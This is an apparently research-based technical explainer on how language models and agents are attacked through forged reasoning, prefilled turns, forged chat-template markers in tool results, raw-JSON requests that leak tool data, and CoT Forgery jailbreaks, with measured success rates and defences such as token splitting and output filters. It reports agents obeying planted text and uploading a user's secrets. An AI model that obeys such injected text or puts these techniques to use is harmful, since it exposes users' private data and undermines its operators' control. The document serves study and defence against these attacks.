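Reasoning is only one part of what appears under the assistant role. With response prefilling, a developer writes the first words of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended this to skip introductory remarks, get a fixed format such as JSON, and keep a character consistent in role-play. For example, if the developer begins the reply with an opening brace, the model will probably continue with JSON, and the brace appears under the assistant role even though the developer wrote it.

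According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview and all models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject a prefilled reply. Earlier models accept one only while thinking is off, a restriction in place since at least 2025. The only models in Anthropic's current documentation that still accept one are Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026.

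People who run an open model can prefill whatever they like, because they build the token stream themselves. For example, prefilling empty think tags switches off Qwen3's reasoning.

The restriction on Claude applies only to the last message in a request, so a developer can still include a complete assistant turn that Claude did not write. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, how to add a turn from another company's model as text and tool calls, and notes that Claude's earlier thinking remains valid. The assistant messages in one conversation can therefore have several authors, and the signature is evidence of Claude's authorship only for the thinking blocks. The signature does not cover reasoning that a model writes into its visible answer by mistake.

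### Why a valid signature does not stop forged reasoning

Signed blocks make it hard for an outsider to put invented text into the reasoning field, but an attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't need that field. Suppose an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 writes a thinking block, then fetches a page containing a planted paragraph that imitates the model's reasoning. The developer's program returns the thinking block unchanged, followed by a tool result that contains the page. The API accepts the request because the signature is valid and nothing before the block has changed. The forged paragraph needs no signature, because a tool result may contain any text.

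After finishing its checks, the server decrypts the thinking block and builds the model's input, in which the real reasoning and the forged paragraph are both sequences of tokens. They have different labels, but the labels help only if the model has learned to respect them, and researchers have shown that models sometimes mistake such outside text for their own reasoning. The same can happen with text in a user message. Verifying the real block more strictly would not help, because the attacker has not changed it.

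If Claude accepts the forged conclusion, it may repeat that conclusion in its next thinking block. The block receives a valid signature because Claude wrote it. It also passes the context check on later requests, provided the attacker's page is still in the history. Claude can then read the false conclusion again as part of its own authentic reasoning.

Anthropic advises developers to use only tool results to supply files that the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust. It also advises developers who remove injected text from the history to remove every thinking block after the point where the text first appeared. For models and accounts where Anthropic enforces the context check, those blocks would fail anyway once the text was gone. Where Anthropic doesn't enforce it, as for older accounts using Fable 5.1 with the default setting, the blocks still reach the model unless the developer deletes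 them.

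## Reasoning and tool data that appear in the visible answer

Signatures protect a model's reasoning while a developer stores it and sends it back, but they don't keep it out of the answer the user reads. When a model writes its answer, its input contains its reasoning, its tool calls and everything the tools returned, and it can copy from any of these. The copied text may include another customer's records, a company's internal instructions or a remark in the reasoning about someone's illness.

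The error that lets private text reach the user can lie in the model, the parser or the application.

| Cause | What happens | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes on the wrong channel | It puts reasoning, a tool call or a tool's data in the message for the user | The model's developer, through training |
| The parser misreads the output | It sorts the model's messages wrongly, for example by treating a tool call as an answer | Whoever maintains the serving software |
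| The application exposes the data | It displays text that the parser had kept separate, or passes on an answer without checking it | The application's developer |

In a chat window these errors can look identical, so a developer usually needs the model's raw output to find the cause.

### A support assistant that disclosed its tool data

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test that the security company Quarkslab ran on a customer's support assistant in a pre-production environment. The assistant used LangChain, an open-source framework that connects language models to tools, document collections and other agents.

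El Yadini's first 129 attempts all asked the assistant for information about itself, and all failed, including some that used fake debugging records or invented tool results. El Yadini then asked only for a format, raw JSON instead of prose, and the second such attempt produced the first leak.

After more than 200 attempts, El Yadini had obtained the structure of the system, including the router that assigns questions to agents and the agents' configuration. The assistant had also disclosed its tool calls with their arguments, the output of its safety classifier, and retrieved documents with their metadata, but it never disclosed the system prompt. Some of the retrieved documents were internal procedures for support staff, and a small script was enough to collect them subject by subject.

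To keep the customer's details confidential, El Yadini demonstrates the leak on a mock assistant for an invented health insurer. In one example, a user asks the same question about an insurance claim twice. The assistant first replies in prose, but when the user requests raw JSON, it returns the tool's raw output. The mock assistant runs on GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab did not know which model its customer used. El Yadini notes that the demonstration shows how such a leak can happen, but not how often.

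The assistant's safety classifier did not prevent the leaks. Its system prompt also contained a protective rule, but El Yadini says such a rule "reads the question, not the answer". A request for JSON doesn't mention anything forbidden, so the model may not recognise it as a request for protected data.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, found the same weakness in a larger experiment with a different kind of request. The system prompt contained invented records of three people and a rule that the user could see only their own. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, leaked data in 26% of direct requests for another person's social security number and diagnosis. When the user instead stated a wrong value and asked the model to correct it, the rate rose to 96%. For the larger Apertus 70B, it rose from 4% to 95%. Results varied widely between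 models, and the two versions of Gemma 4 leaked data in at most 1% of these correction requests.

The vulnerable part of the mock system is an endpoint in the application's own backend that returns whatever the model generates, in this case including private data. El Yadini does not blame LangChain, which he describes as a messenger between the model and the other components.

For this reason El Yadini recommends filtering the output, which he calls the only fix that holds. A filter examines the finished answer, so the phrasing of the request doesn't matter. But an answer can disclose a fact without containing text a filter would recognise. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B, with reasoning switched on, whether a person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. A refusal was evidence of a diagnosis, because the model refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis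 and for 25% of those who did not. Most of the remaining people without a diagnosis received a plain "no".

Developers can also limit what the model receives. If a claims tool returns only the fields that the customer is allowed to see, a request for its raw output reveals nothing more.

### Harmony markup and misplaced reasoning

Some leaks occur without an attacker. In the LangChain forum thread *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes an agent built to search a user manual. The agent worked when a question needed only a couple of searches, but with about five or more it sometimes produced a raw tool call with Harmony's markers, and the software displayed this as the final answer and stopped.

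The developer traced the problem to a function call on the analysis channel, which the software did not handle. Calls to a developer's own functions belong on the commentary channel. Another participant blamed the model and expected other frameworks to have the same trouble. Both explanations are partly right, because the model broke a rule of the format, but it normally calls its built-in tools on analysis, so a parser should handle calls there. The developer's workaround recognises the misplaced call and runs it, so software can recover from the model's error. The exposed call contained only a search for release notes, but another agent's call might contain a customer's name or account number.

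Other reports are harder to diagnose. In *[Bug] GPT-OSS-120B*, a user of the hosting company Groq reports that replies to 4 of 10 requests began with text resembling reasoning, although the user had set reasoning to hidden. Either the model wrote its reasoning on the final channel or the parser failed to remove it.

In the thread *AI Agent Node outputs internal "Thinking Process" after upgrading to v1.123.0*, a user running gpt-oss-20b in n8n, a program for automating work tasks, found the correct message in the component that calls the model, but the agent component displayed the reasoning along with it. The reasoning and the message were still separate one step before the user saw them, which suggests an error in the application.

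A developer who logged every exchange with Claude found sentences that sounded like planning in an ordinary text block, outside the signed thinking. In another exchange, Claude submitted a Python script with six lines of comments that seemed to reconsider its approach. The developer wondered whether the API had mislabelled the text. The style alone doesn't prove that the text was private reasoning, because a model may also explain its plans to the user, and programmers often explain their choices in comments. A program that audits only signed blocks would miss this text.

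### How often reasoning contains private data

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat private data in their reasoning and how often that reasoning reaches the answer. They created profiles of 20 invented people, each with 26 items such as name, age and health conditions. They combined these with eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, to produce 4,160 prompts. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it should share one item in one situation, and told it to keep its reasoning inside think tags and to use placeholders there instead of the private data.

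The eight open reasoning models in this test mostly did not follow the instruction to use placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used at least one in 5% of its reasoning traces, and the other seven did so in about 1% or fewer. Private data appeared in 19% of traces for the best model, 78% for the worst, and between 49% and 55% for the other six. In about three quarters of the 100 leaking traces the researchers examined, the model had simply recalled one item, such as the user's age when asked about it.

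To detect reasoning in the answers, the researchers searched for phrases that often begin a model's reasoning. They found such text in 5.55% of answers on average, and in 26.4% for the worst model, s1. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly used a placeholder for the user's age, closed its reasoning and refused to answer. It then started reasoning again in the visible answer and stated the age. This was the model's error, since no parser could have identified the text after the closing tag as reasoning.

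Green and colleagues examined 100 answers that disclosed private data and attributed only 9.4% of the leaks to the model repeating its reasoning in the answer. They attributed 39.8% to the model misjudging the situation, for example by treating the information as something a restaurant needed. Perfect separation of channels would not prevent leaks caused by misjudgement, because the model shares that data deliberately.

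When the researchers made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy of the answers improved by 9.85 percentage points on average, but private data appeared in the reasoning 12.35 points more often. An attacker can extract this data by injecting a simple request to repeat the reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this request revealed at least one more private item than extracting the system prompt did.

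Otroshi Shahreza found a similar pattern in newer models. In the four model families that can reason before answering, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected records only in the reasoning. For Qwen3 8B, turning on reasoning reduced leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked in either the answer or the reasoning. For Apertus 8B, turning on reasoning increased leaks in the answer from 69% to 79%, and 87% of replies leaked in either the answer or the reasoning.

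Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Safer Reasoning Traces*. They tested six models with 11 types of personal data and found leaks in 52.3% of replies to plain requests and 86.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. However, the second prompt also asked for JSON with separate fields for the steps and the answer. Since a request for JSON was enough to cause leaks in Quarkslab's test, the format may account for part of the increase.

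These experiments used prompts full of invented personal data, so their rates don't apply to ordinary use. Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026) quotes a study that found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials in 315,320 hidden blocks of real reasoning from public repositories, a combined rate of about one per 570 blocks.

### Why OpenAI tells developers to hide raw reasoning

OpenAI advises against showing users the raw reasoning of gpt-oss because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. The measurements above support the second reason, since a model can follow a confidentiality rule in its answer but break it in its reasoning. An application that displays both would then show users the confidential information.

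Kundel asks hosting companies to return the reasoning to developers for use between tool calls. If they do, each application has to hide the reasoning from users, and a mistake such as the one in n8n can expose it. OpenAI recommends showing users a filtered summary instead of the raw reasoning, but doesn't say whether the filter also removes personal data.

Hidden reasoning can also leak later if it remains in the conversation. Otroshi Shahreza removed the other person's record after the first reply, left the model's reasoning in the history and asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of the 57 conversations where the first reply had leaked data only in its reasoning. Harmony's rule of dropping old reasoning after a final answer would prevent this kind of leak.

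### Reducing leaks in the reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to repeat private data while reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza found that this did not significantly reduce hidden leaks in any model tested. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, had more success with prompts on state-of-the-art models, but weaker models needed further training. Whether an instruction works may therefore depend on the model's capability.

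Software can also edit the reasoning before the model answers. Green and colleagues let each model finish reasoning, replaced the private data in its reasoning with placeholders, and had the model write its answer. The privacy of the answers improved by only 3 percentage points on average, while the models' ability to share the right information fell by 8 points. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were no more private than before, because they took the data from the original prompt instead of the edited reasoning.

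In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a general failure to follow instructions while reasoning. Their training examples are mostly maths problems with instructions such as to reason in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein, and contain no private data. The researchers trained one set of additional weights for the reasoning and another for the answer, and switched from the first to the second when the reasoning ended. On two privacy benchmarks, six models improved by about 22 percentage points on average, and the largest gain was 51.9 points. Some models became worse at their tasks.

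Training a model's reasoning could also teach it to hide misbehaviour, which is why OpenAI did not directly train the reasoning of gpt-oss. Puerto and colleagues point out that they taught models to follow explicit instructions and did not train them against a monitor.

The remaining option, which El Yadini recommends, is to filter the output. Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of filter: fixed patterns such as the @ sign in an e-mail address, a statistical text classifier, a model that recognises names and similar items, and a second language model used as a judge. None was best for every model or every amount of reasoning, so a company would have to test its filter on the output of the model it uses.

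## Forged message markers in tool results

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text into the model's input and can try to disguise its source. One way is a forged marker, which is text in untrusted content that imitates the markers of a chat template. For example, a web page can contain what looks like the end of the tool message, followed by what looks like the start of a user message.

Splitting a forged marker into ordinary tokens should prevent a model from treating it as a real message boundary. But some widely used software doesn't split forged markers, and some models treat them as real boundaries even when they are split.

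Researchers first studied the weakness as a way to jailbreak models. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that models must follow a chat template but users don't have to, and used this to get past the safety training of eight models. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that removing special tokens from the input protects a model less than expected.

### ChatInject

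*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) used forged markers for indirect prompt injection. It compared two versions of an attack that planted the same words in a tool result. The plain version was a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions, followed by the attacker's instruction. The forged version copied the target model's own template, putting the stock phrase between system-message markers and the instruction between user-message markers. Because the words were the same, any difference in success came from the markers.

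In tests on six open models, forged markers raised the average attack success rate from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on the Slack, travel and banking parts of AgentDojo.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
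| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |

gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5 almost never obeyed the plain version, yet with forged markers gpt-oss-120b obeyed about half of the injections on AgentDojo. A model's resistance to plain injections is therefore poor evidence that it will resist forged ones.

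Grok-2 gained only 1.2 points on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitating its template confers little authority because the role markers are weak, little more than a light separator between messages. This can't be the whole explanation, since imitating the same template roughly tripled Grok-2's rate on AgentDojo. The researchers also accessed all the models through hosted services, so they couldn't observe how each service encoded the markers. Some of the differences between models may come from the services.

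The attack usually worked best with the target model's own template. GLM-4.5 followed 57.2% of the InjecAgent injections written in its own template, but at most 0.3% of those written in any other model's. On AgentDojo, other models' templates often had some effect. For example, Qwen3-235B followed 36.0% of injections in the gpt-oss template, compared with 17.5% in plain text.

In a further test, the researchers planted an invented conversation in which an assistant gradually agrees to the attacker's request. Averaged over both benchmarks, the attack succeeded in 13.8% of cases with plain typed role names, the kind developers used before 2023, and in 45.6% with template markers.

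The attacks also disrupted the user's own tasks. On AgentDojo, Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of these tasks under plain injection but only 35.0% under forged markers. Some defences add text to the prompt, such as repeating the user's request after the tool result. Even with these defences, forged markers succeeded more often than plain injections did without any defence. Separate programs that detect injections lowered the attacks' success rate, but they discarded the entire tool result when they raised an alarm, so the agent often could not finish its task.

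### One marker, two encodings

Chang and colleagues also rewrote the markers in Unicode characters that look almost the same to a human reader as the originals. On AgentDojo, the attack's success rate fell to 17.5% for Qwen3-235B, 0.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 1.5% for Llama 4, about the same as for plain injection. But the rewriting changed both the marker's characters and its token numbers, so the test doesn't show which the models had responded to.

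In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the characters fixed and changed only the tokens. (Yan Zhan led this study, and Qiusi Zhan led InjecAgent.) Qwen3's marker for the start of a message, for example, can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and both decode to the same text. An attacker controls only the characters, because the software that runs the model determines the encoding.

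A text log doesn't show which encoding the model received, so Zhan and colleagues recommend that studies of such attacks include the token numbers. They also found that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, the serving program discussed earlier, passed the text of a marker to the model as the real reserved token when it appeared in a user message or tool result. They confirmed this for six markers.

#### Three conditions with identical text

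For their main experiment, Zhan and colleagues replaced the harmless tool result in InjecAgent's cases with a forged block. The block closes the tool message, opens a system message with the attacker's instruction, and then opens a user message. An attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the attacker's tool. The researchers ran each case under three conditions, using the same text in each.

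| Condition | How the forged markers reach the model | Length of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | As reserved tokens | Unchanged |
| Split | As ordinary tokens | 7 to 33 tokens longer |
| Matched | As reserved tokens | As long as Split, because ordinary words at the start of the tool result take up extra tokens |

Comparing Reserved with Split alone would be misleading. Splitting a marker removes the reserved token, but it also makes the input longer, and an unusual division of text into tokens can change a model's behaviour by itself. Matched adds the same number of tokens without touching the markers. The researchers call the remaining difference the identity gap:

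Δ = success(Matched) − success(Split)

Llama-3.1-8B serves as an example. In the direct-harm cases, where the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time under Matched and 39.7% under Split:

Δ = 97.8 − 39.7 = 58.1 percentage points

The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 58.2. Under Reserved the rate was 98.2%, so the extra tokens alone lowered the attacker's success rate by only about 0.4 points. Nearly all of the drop came from losing the reserved tokens.

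The full results also include a plaintext condition, in which the injection names the roles in ordinary words, without template markers. Each row covers 400 cases, each run three to five times. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Model and attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
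| Qwen3-8B, data theft | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data theft | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data theft | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, data theft | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |

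The gap was between 39 and 66 points on three of the four model families. For Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, a forged template in ordinary tokens was less effective than an injection with no template. The gap was statistically significant in every run of every row except the one for data theft on Qwen3-8B.

The gap also persisted with different cases, a second program for running the models, and extra tokens right next to the marker. Two other forged blocks produced gaps of about 55 and 62 points on Llama-3.1.

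Forging a user message instead of a system message barely changed the gap between the reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1. On these models, the reserved marker's advantage seems to come from opening a new message, regardless of whether that message is a system or user message. On GLM-4.5, the gap was 25 points smaller with a user message because the split user marker worked much better than the split system marker.

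#### Complete agent tasks

The identity gap also appeared in AgentDojo's complete tasks. It was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for the larger Qwen3-32B across 409 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal.

A second test covered ten combinations of model and application. Attacks succeeded more often under Reserved than under Split in all ten, and for six of them the difference was significant in every run. For Llama-3.1 in the banking application, the attack success rate fell from 22.5% under Reserved to 6.7% under Split, while the agent completed about as many of the users' own tasks under both.

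These gaps are smaller in percentage points partly because the attacks succeed less often even when the markers aren't split, which leaves less room for a reduction. In the second test, the success rate under Reserved ranged from 2.4% to 41.3%.

### Why Qwen3-8B is different

On Qwen3-8B, the forged template kept most of its effectiveness without reserved tokens. It succeeded in 75.3% of direct-harm cases under Split, compared with 20.4% for plaintext, so the model evidently responds to the text of the markers.

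To test how exact the text had to be, Zhan and colleagues capitalised one letter in each split marker. This lowered success on Qwen3-8B by 39 points but changed it by less than 10 points on the other models. Qwen3-8B therefore responds to the exact spelling of its markers even when they arrive as ordinary tokens. Writing style is another cue to the source of a text.

Whether the model recognises the markers depends heavily on its reasoning. Qwen3-8B normally reasons before it acts, and the researchers ran the same direct-harm cases with this reasoning on and off.

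| Setting | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 74.7% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 8.8 points |
| Without reasoning | 35.7% | 85.5% | 86.8% | 49.8 points |

Without reasoning, reserved markers worked slightly better, but split markers succeeded less than half as often. The share of replies to split markers that contained no tool call rose from 25% to 64%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-8B can act on a reserved marker directly, but has to infer from the text that a split marker starts a new message. Reasoning helped the split-marker attack succeed, though one might expect it to help a model detect the attack.

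Switching off reasoning widened the gap from 17.6 to 34.7 points on Qwen3-32B. It changed the gap by only 2 to 4 points on GLM-4.5, because split markers rarely worked on that model even with reasoning, so their success rate could not fall much further.

### The vector behind the marker

A model looks up each token number in a table and calculates with the vector it finds there, a list of values learned in training. A reserved marker has one vector, while the same marker written as six ordinary tokens has six. The identity gap could therefore depend on the particular token or on what its vector contains.

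Zhan and colleagues kept the token sequence of the Reserved condition and replaced only the vectors at the markers' positions. They did this for two models on all 510 direct-harm cases.

| Vector at each marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| The vector of a different reserved token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| The vector of the most similar ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
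| The average of the vectors of the marker's ordinary tokens | 76.9% | 58.4% |

For comparison, success under Split in this experiment was 78.2% for Qwen3-8B and 39.8% for Llama-3.1.

The substitute reserved tokens have other purposes. Qwen3's marks the end of a text, and Llama's marks a call to a built-in tool. Yet they worked almost as well as the real markers or slightly better. The models therefore seem to respond to something the vectors of reserved tokens have in common rather than to the exact meaning of one marker.

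On Llama-3.1, a single ordinary vector restored the attack completely, but the average of several ordinary vectors did not. The tokenizer's settings mark certain tokens as reserved, but the model receives only their vectors, so it may also treat an ordinary token with a similar enough vector as a boundary. On Qwen3-8B, neither ordinary vector worked better than splitting the marker. The researchers made these replacements inside the model, so the experiment explains the effect, but an outsider couldn't carry out the same attack by sending text.

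### The effect of instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use instruction tuning to teach it to hold conversations and follow requests. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning. They wrote the beginning of a tool call and compared each model's scores for two continuations, the name of the attacker's tool and the name of the tool the user needed. They used these scores because they couldn't count tool calls, since base models do not stop at the end of a message.

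They measured the difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and then calculated how much more the model favoured the attacker's tool under Matched than under Split. A positive number means reserved markers help the attacker.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

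An advantage of d logits multiplies the odds by eᵈ, so the 0.68-logit advantage of reserved markers in the tuned Qwen3-8B roughly doubled the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's. Reserved markers had a clear advantage in all three tuned models but in none of the base models. The size of the change from base to tuned model varied widely.

Zhan and colleagues propose that the model learns to treat the vectors of reserved markers as reliable signals of a new message, because during instruction tuning these markers appear only where a message really begins or ends. A forged marker with the same vector triggers the same learned association. The explanation fits the measurements, though the researchers did not observe the association forming during training. It also resembles the argument in *When Context Gets Root* that models learn to favour privileged roles from ordinary training conversations.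 If it is right, developers can't simply train the association away, because the model relies on it to follow genuine conversations.

### An earlier study that found no effect

In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (February 2026), Deng, Xiao and colleagues tested attacks on Qwen3-8B that succeeded with a forged template but failed as plain instructions. Splitting each of the template's markers into single characters lowered the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the markers' brackets instead lowered it to 0.05%. The researchers concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and not on particular special tokens.

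Zhan and colleagues reply that this measure was already at its ceiling. They selected their own cases in a similar way, began a tool call for the model and measured the probability that it would name the attacker's tool. For Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers into characters lowered this probability only from 99.998% to 99.860%, much as in the earlier study. But when Qwen3-8B wrote complete replies, the same kind of splitting lowered attack success by 54 points. For Llama-3.1, splitting lowered the probability of naming the attacker's tool from 95.52% to 55.72%.

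Both results for Qwen3-8B can be true because they measure different things. A model may be almost certain to name the attacker's tool when someone has started the tool call for it, but often not start the call on its own. Whether it starts the call matters more for security, since an agent has to make the call before it can do harm.

The reply leaves some questions about the earlier result open. Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of producing the tool call itself, so the two measurements may not be identical. Deng and colleagues also found their forged text through an automated search, while Zhan and colleagues used a fixed block for each model family.

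On Qwen3-8B, the size of the gap depends on the forged text. Zhan and colleagues tried two other forged blocks on this model. One produced a gap of 18.8 points, and the other produced none because it succeeded in about 94% of cases under all three conditions. Their reply therefore shows that the earlier measure could miss a large effect, but it does not show how large the effect would have been with Deng and colleagues' own text. The earlier conclusion is also partly right for Qwen3-8B, where the text of the markers contributes more than the reserved tokens do.

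### Splitting markers as a defence

The standard defence for open models is the option that Hugging Face added in 2023 to split special tokens into ordinary ones. The option is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation. Turning it on for untrusted text creates the Split condition, so the identity gap estimates how much protection the option provides.

Developers have to apply the option only to the untrusted parts of the input, because applying it to everything also splits the genuine markers. If the software splits a marker in a tool result but then joins all the text and encodes it again, the tokenizer turns the marker back into a reserved token. The software therefore has to track which text is untrusted until the final encoding. When Willison wrote about the option in 2024, he expected Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates to handle the problem,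 but wanted confirmation. The test of vLLM shows that developers can't assume their serving software handles it.

#### Tokens that the option misses

The option splits only tokens that a model's settings list as special. Many models also have tokens that mark tool calls, tool results or reasoning, but their settings often list these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. The option leaves such tokens whole and gives no warning.

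Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. Many shared tokenizer settings, leaving 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option missed at least one such token that an attacker could insert. The median number of missed tokens was four. The affected models included versions of Qwen3, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Llama-3.1, Llama-3.3 and both gpt-oss models had no such tokens.

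This leaves the tool channel partly unprotected, although untrusted text most often arrives there. To measure the consequences, the researchers forged a second tool result using only tokens that the option misses. The identity gap was between 9.4 and 19.9 points on the four models they tested. When both attacks used reserved tokens, the forged tool result had a success rate 18 to 51 points lower than the forged system message. Its identity gap was slightly larger than the forged system message's on the two Qwen3 models, and much smaller on GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B.

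Zhan and colleagues also built an encoder that closes this gap. It encodes trusted and untrusted text separately and never produces a reserved token from untrusted text, regardless of how that token is labeled in the model's settings. The encoder changed no tokens in 562 harmless tool results from the two benchmarks. On 57 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, agents completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant, but the test was too small to reliably detect a loss of less than about 14 percentage points.

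#### What remains after splitting

Forged markers still work even with complete coverage. Under Split, the attacks succeeded in 11.1% of direct-harm cases on GLM-4.5, 39.7% on Llama-3.1 and 75.3% on Qwen3-8B. Attackers who adapted to the defence regained most of the success they had lost.

Splitting is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and defeats many attacks that just copy a model's template. But it protects only the boundary tokens, and the text around them can still mislead the model. The experiment also covers only models that developers run themselves. With a hosted model, the provider chooses the encoding, and customers usually can't check it.

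## Forged reasoning and the measurement of role confusion

Attackers can also disguise the source of a text without markers, by imitating the style of a more trusted source. They have good reason to imitate a reasoning model's own chain of thought (CoT), because the model normally acts on its earlier conclusions without re-examining them. Ye and colleagues call this kind of forged reasoning CoT Forgery. They use it to support the general claim that models judge who wrote a text mainly by its style, and that prompt injections succeed because of the resulting role confusion.

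### Forged reasoning in a user message

Ye and colleagues developed the attack in late 2025 for a red-teaming contest, which they won. OpenAI had invited participants to look for weaknesses in its models. At the time, OpenAI's reasoning models wrote their chains of thought in a distinctive style, with clipped sentences, characteristic words and frequent discussion of safety policy. The researchers think this style probably came from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its safety policies before they answer.

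In the main test, a second language model wrote a forged chain of thought for each harmful request. The forgery imitated the target model's style, cited an invented policy that permitted the request, and concluded that the target should comply. The researchers put the forgery after the request in an ordinary user message, without thinking tags or channel markers. They made only one attempt per request.

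The experiment used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, to test six OpenAI models from 2025. A language model judged the replies and counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the harmful information. Without the forged reasoning, the models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests. OpenAI's own tests of known jailbreaks had produced similarly low rates.

With the forgery, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time. The three GPT-5 models, which had additional safety mechanisms, complied 17% to 52% of the time. The average for all six was about 60%. The attack also worked on models from other companies, with success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

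Ye and colleagues report, in a write-up last updated in June 2026, that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack.

### Forged reasoning in a web page

The attack also works when the forged text arrives through a tool. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a command-line tool and a folder containing a file of secrets, and asked it to summarise a web page. They used 100 Wikipedia pages, each in two versions. One version hid a command to upload the secrets to an outside server, and the other hid a similar command with a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified it. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to upload the file, even if the upload failed.

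The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of trials on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. With forged reasoning, it succeeded in 56% to 70% of trials on all models. In one published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. After reading the page, the agent noted that it was not allowed to upload secrets, but it then accepted the forged justification and uploaded them.

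### Persuasion or imitation

The invented policy might have persuaded the models, as a user's false claim might, so these success rates don't show that the models mistook the forgery for their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested the persuasion explanation by changing either the argument or the style of the forged text.

To test whether the quality of the argument mattered, the researchers replaced the plausible policies with absurd ones. In one example, the forged reasoning says that the model may explain how to make cocaine because the user is wearing a green shirt. Other examples depend on the user having a lucky coin or a dog. Absurd justifications succeeded in 60% of cases and plausible ones in 63%. Persuasion should work better with a better argument, so the quality of the argument can't explain much of the attack's success.

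The researchers had a language model rewrite each forgery in more normal language while keeping its content. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop on every model. If the models had been responding only to the claim that a policy permitted the request, the rewritten forgeries should have worked about as well as the originals.

The rewriting may have changed the content as well as the style, because the instructions also asked for less repetition and less unusual terminology, and terminology is part of the content of text about safety policies. A model might also comply more readily with policy language because it resembles its safety training, without attributing the text to itself. Ye and colleagues therefore needed a way to measure which role a model internally assigns to a text.

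### How role probes work

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of the token from these activations, in this case its role.

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe because user messages usually sound like questions or requests, and text in thinking tags usually sounds like reasoning. A probe trained on conversations could learn to recognise these styles, in which case it would not measure the effect of the tags.

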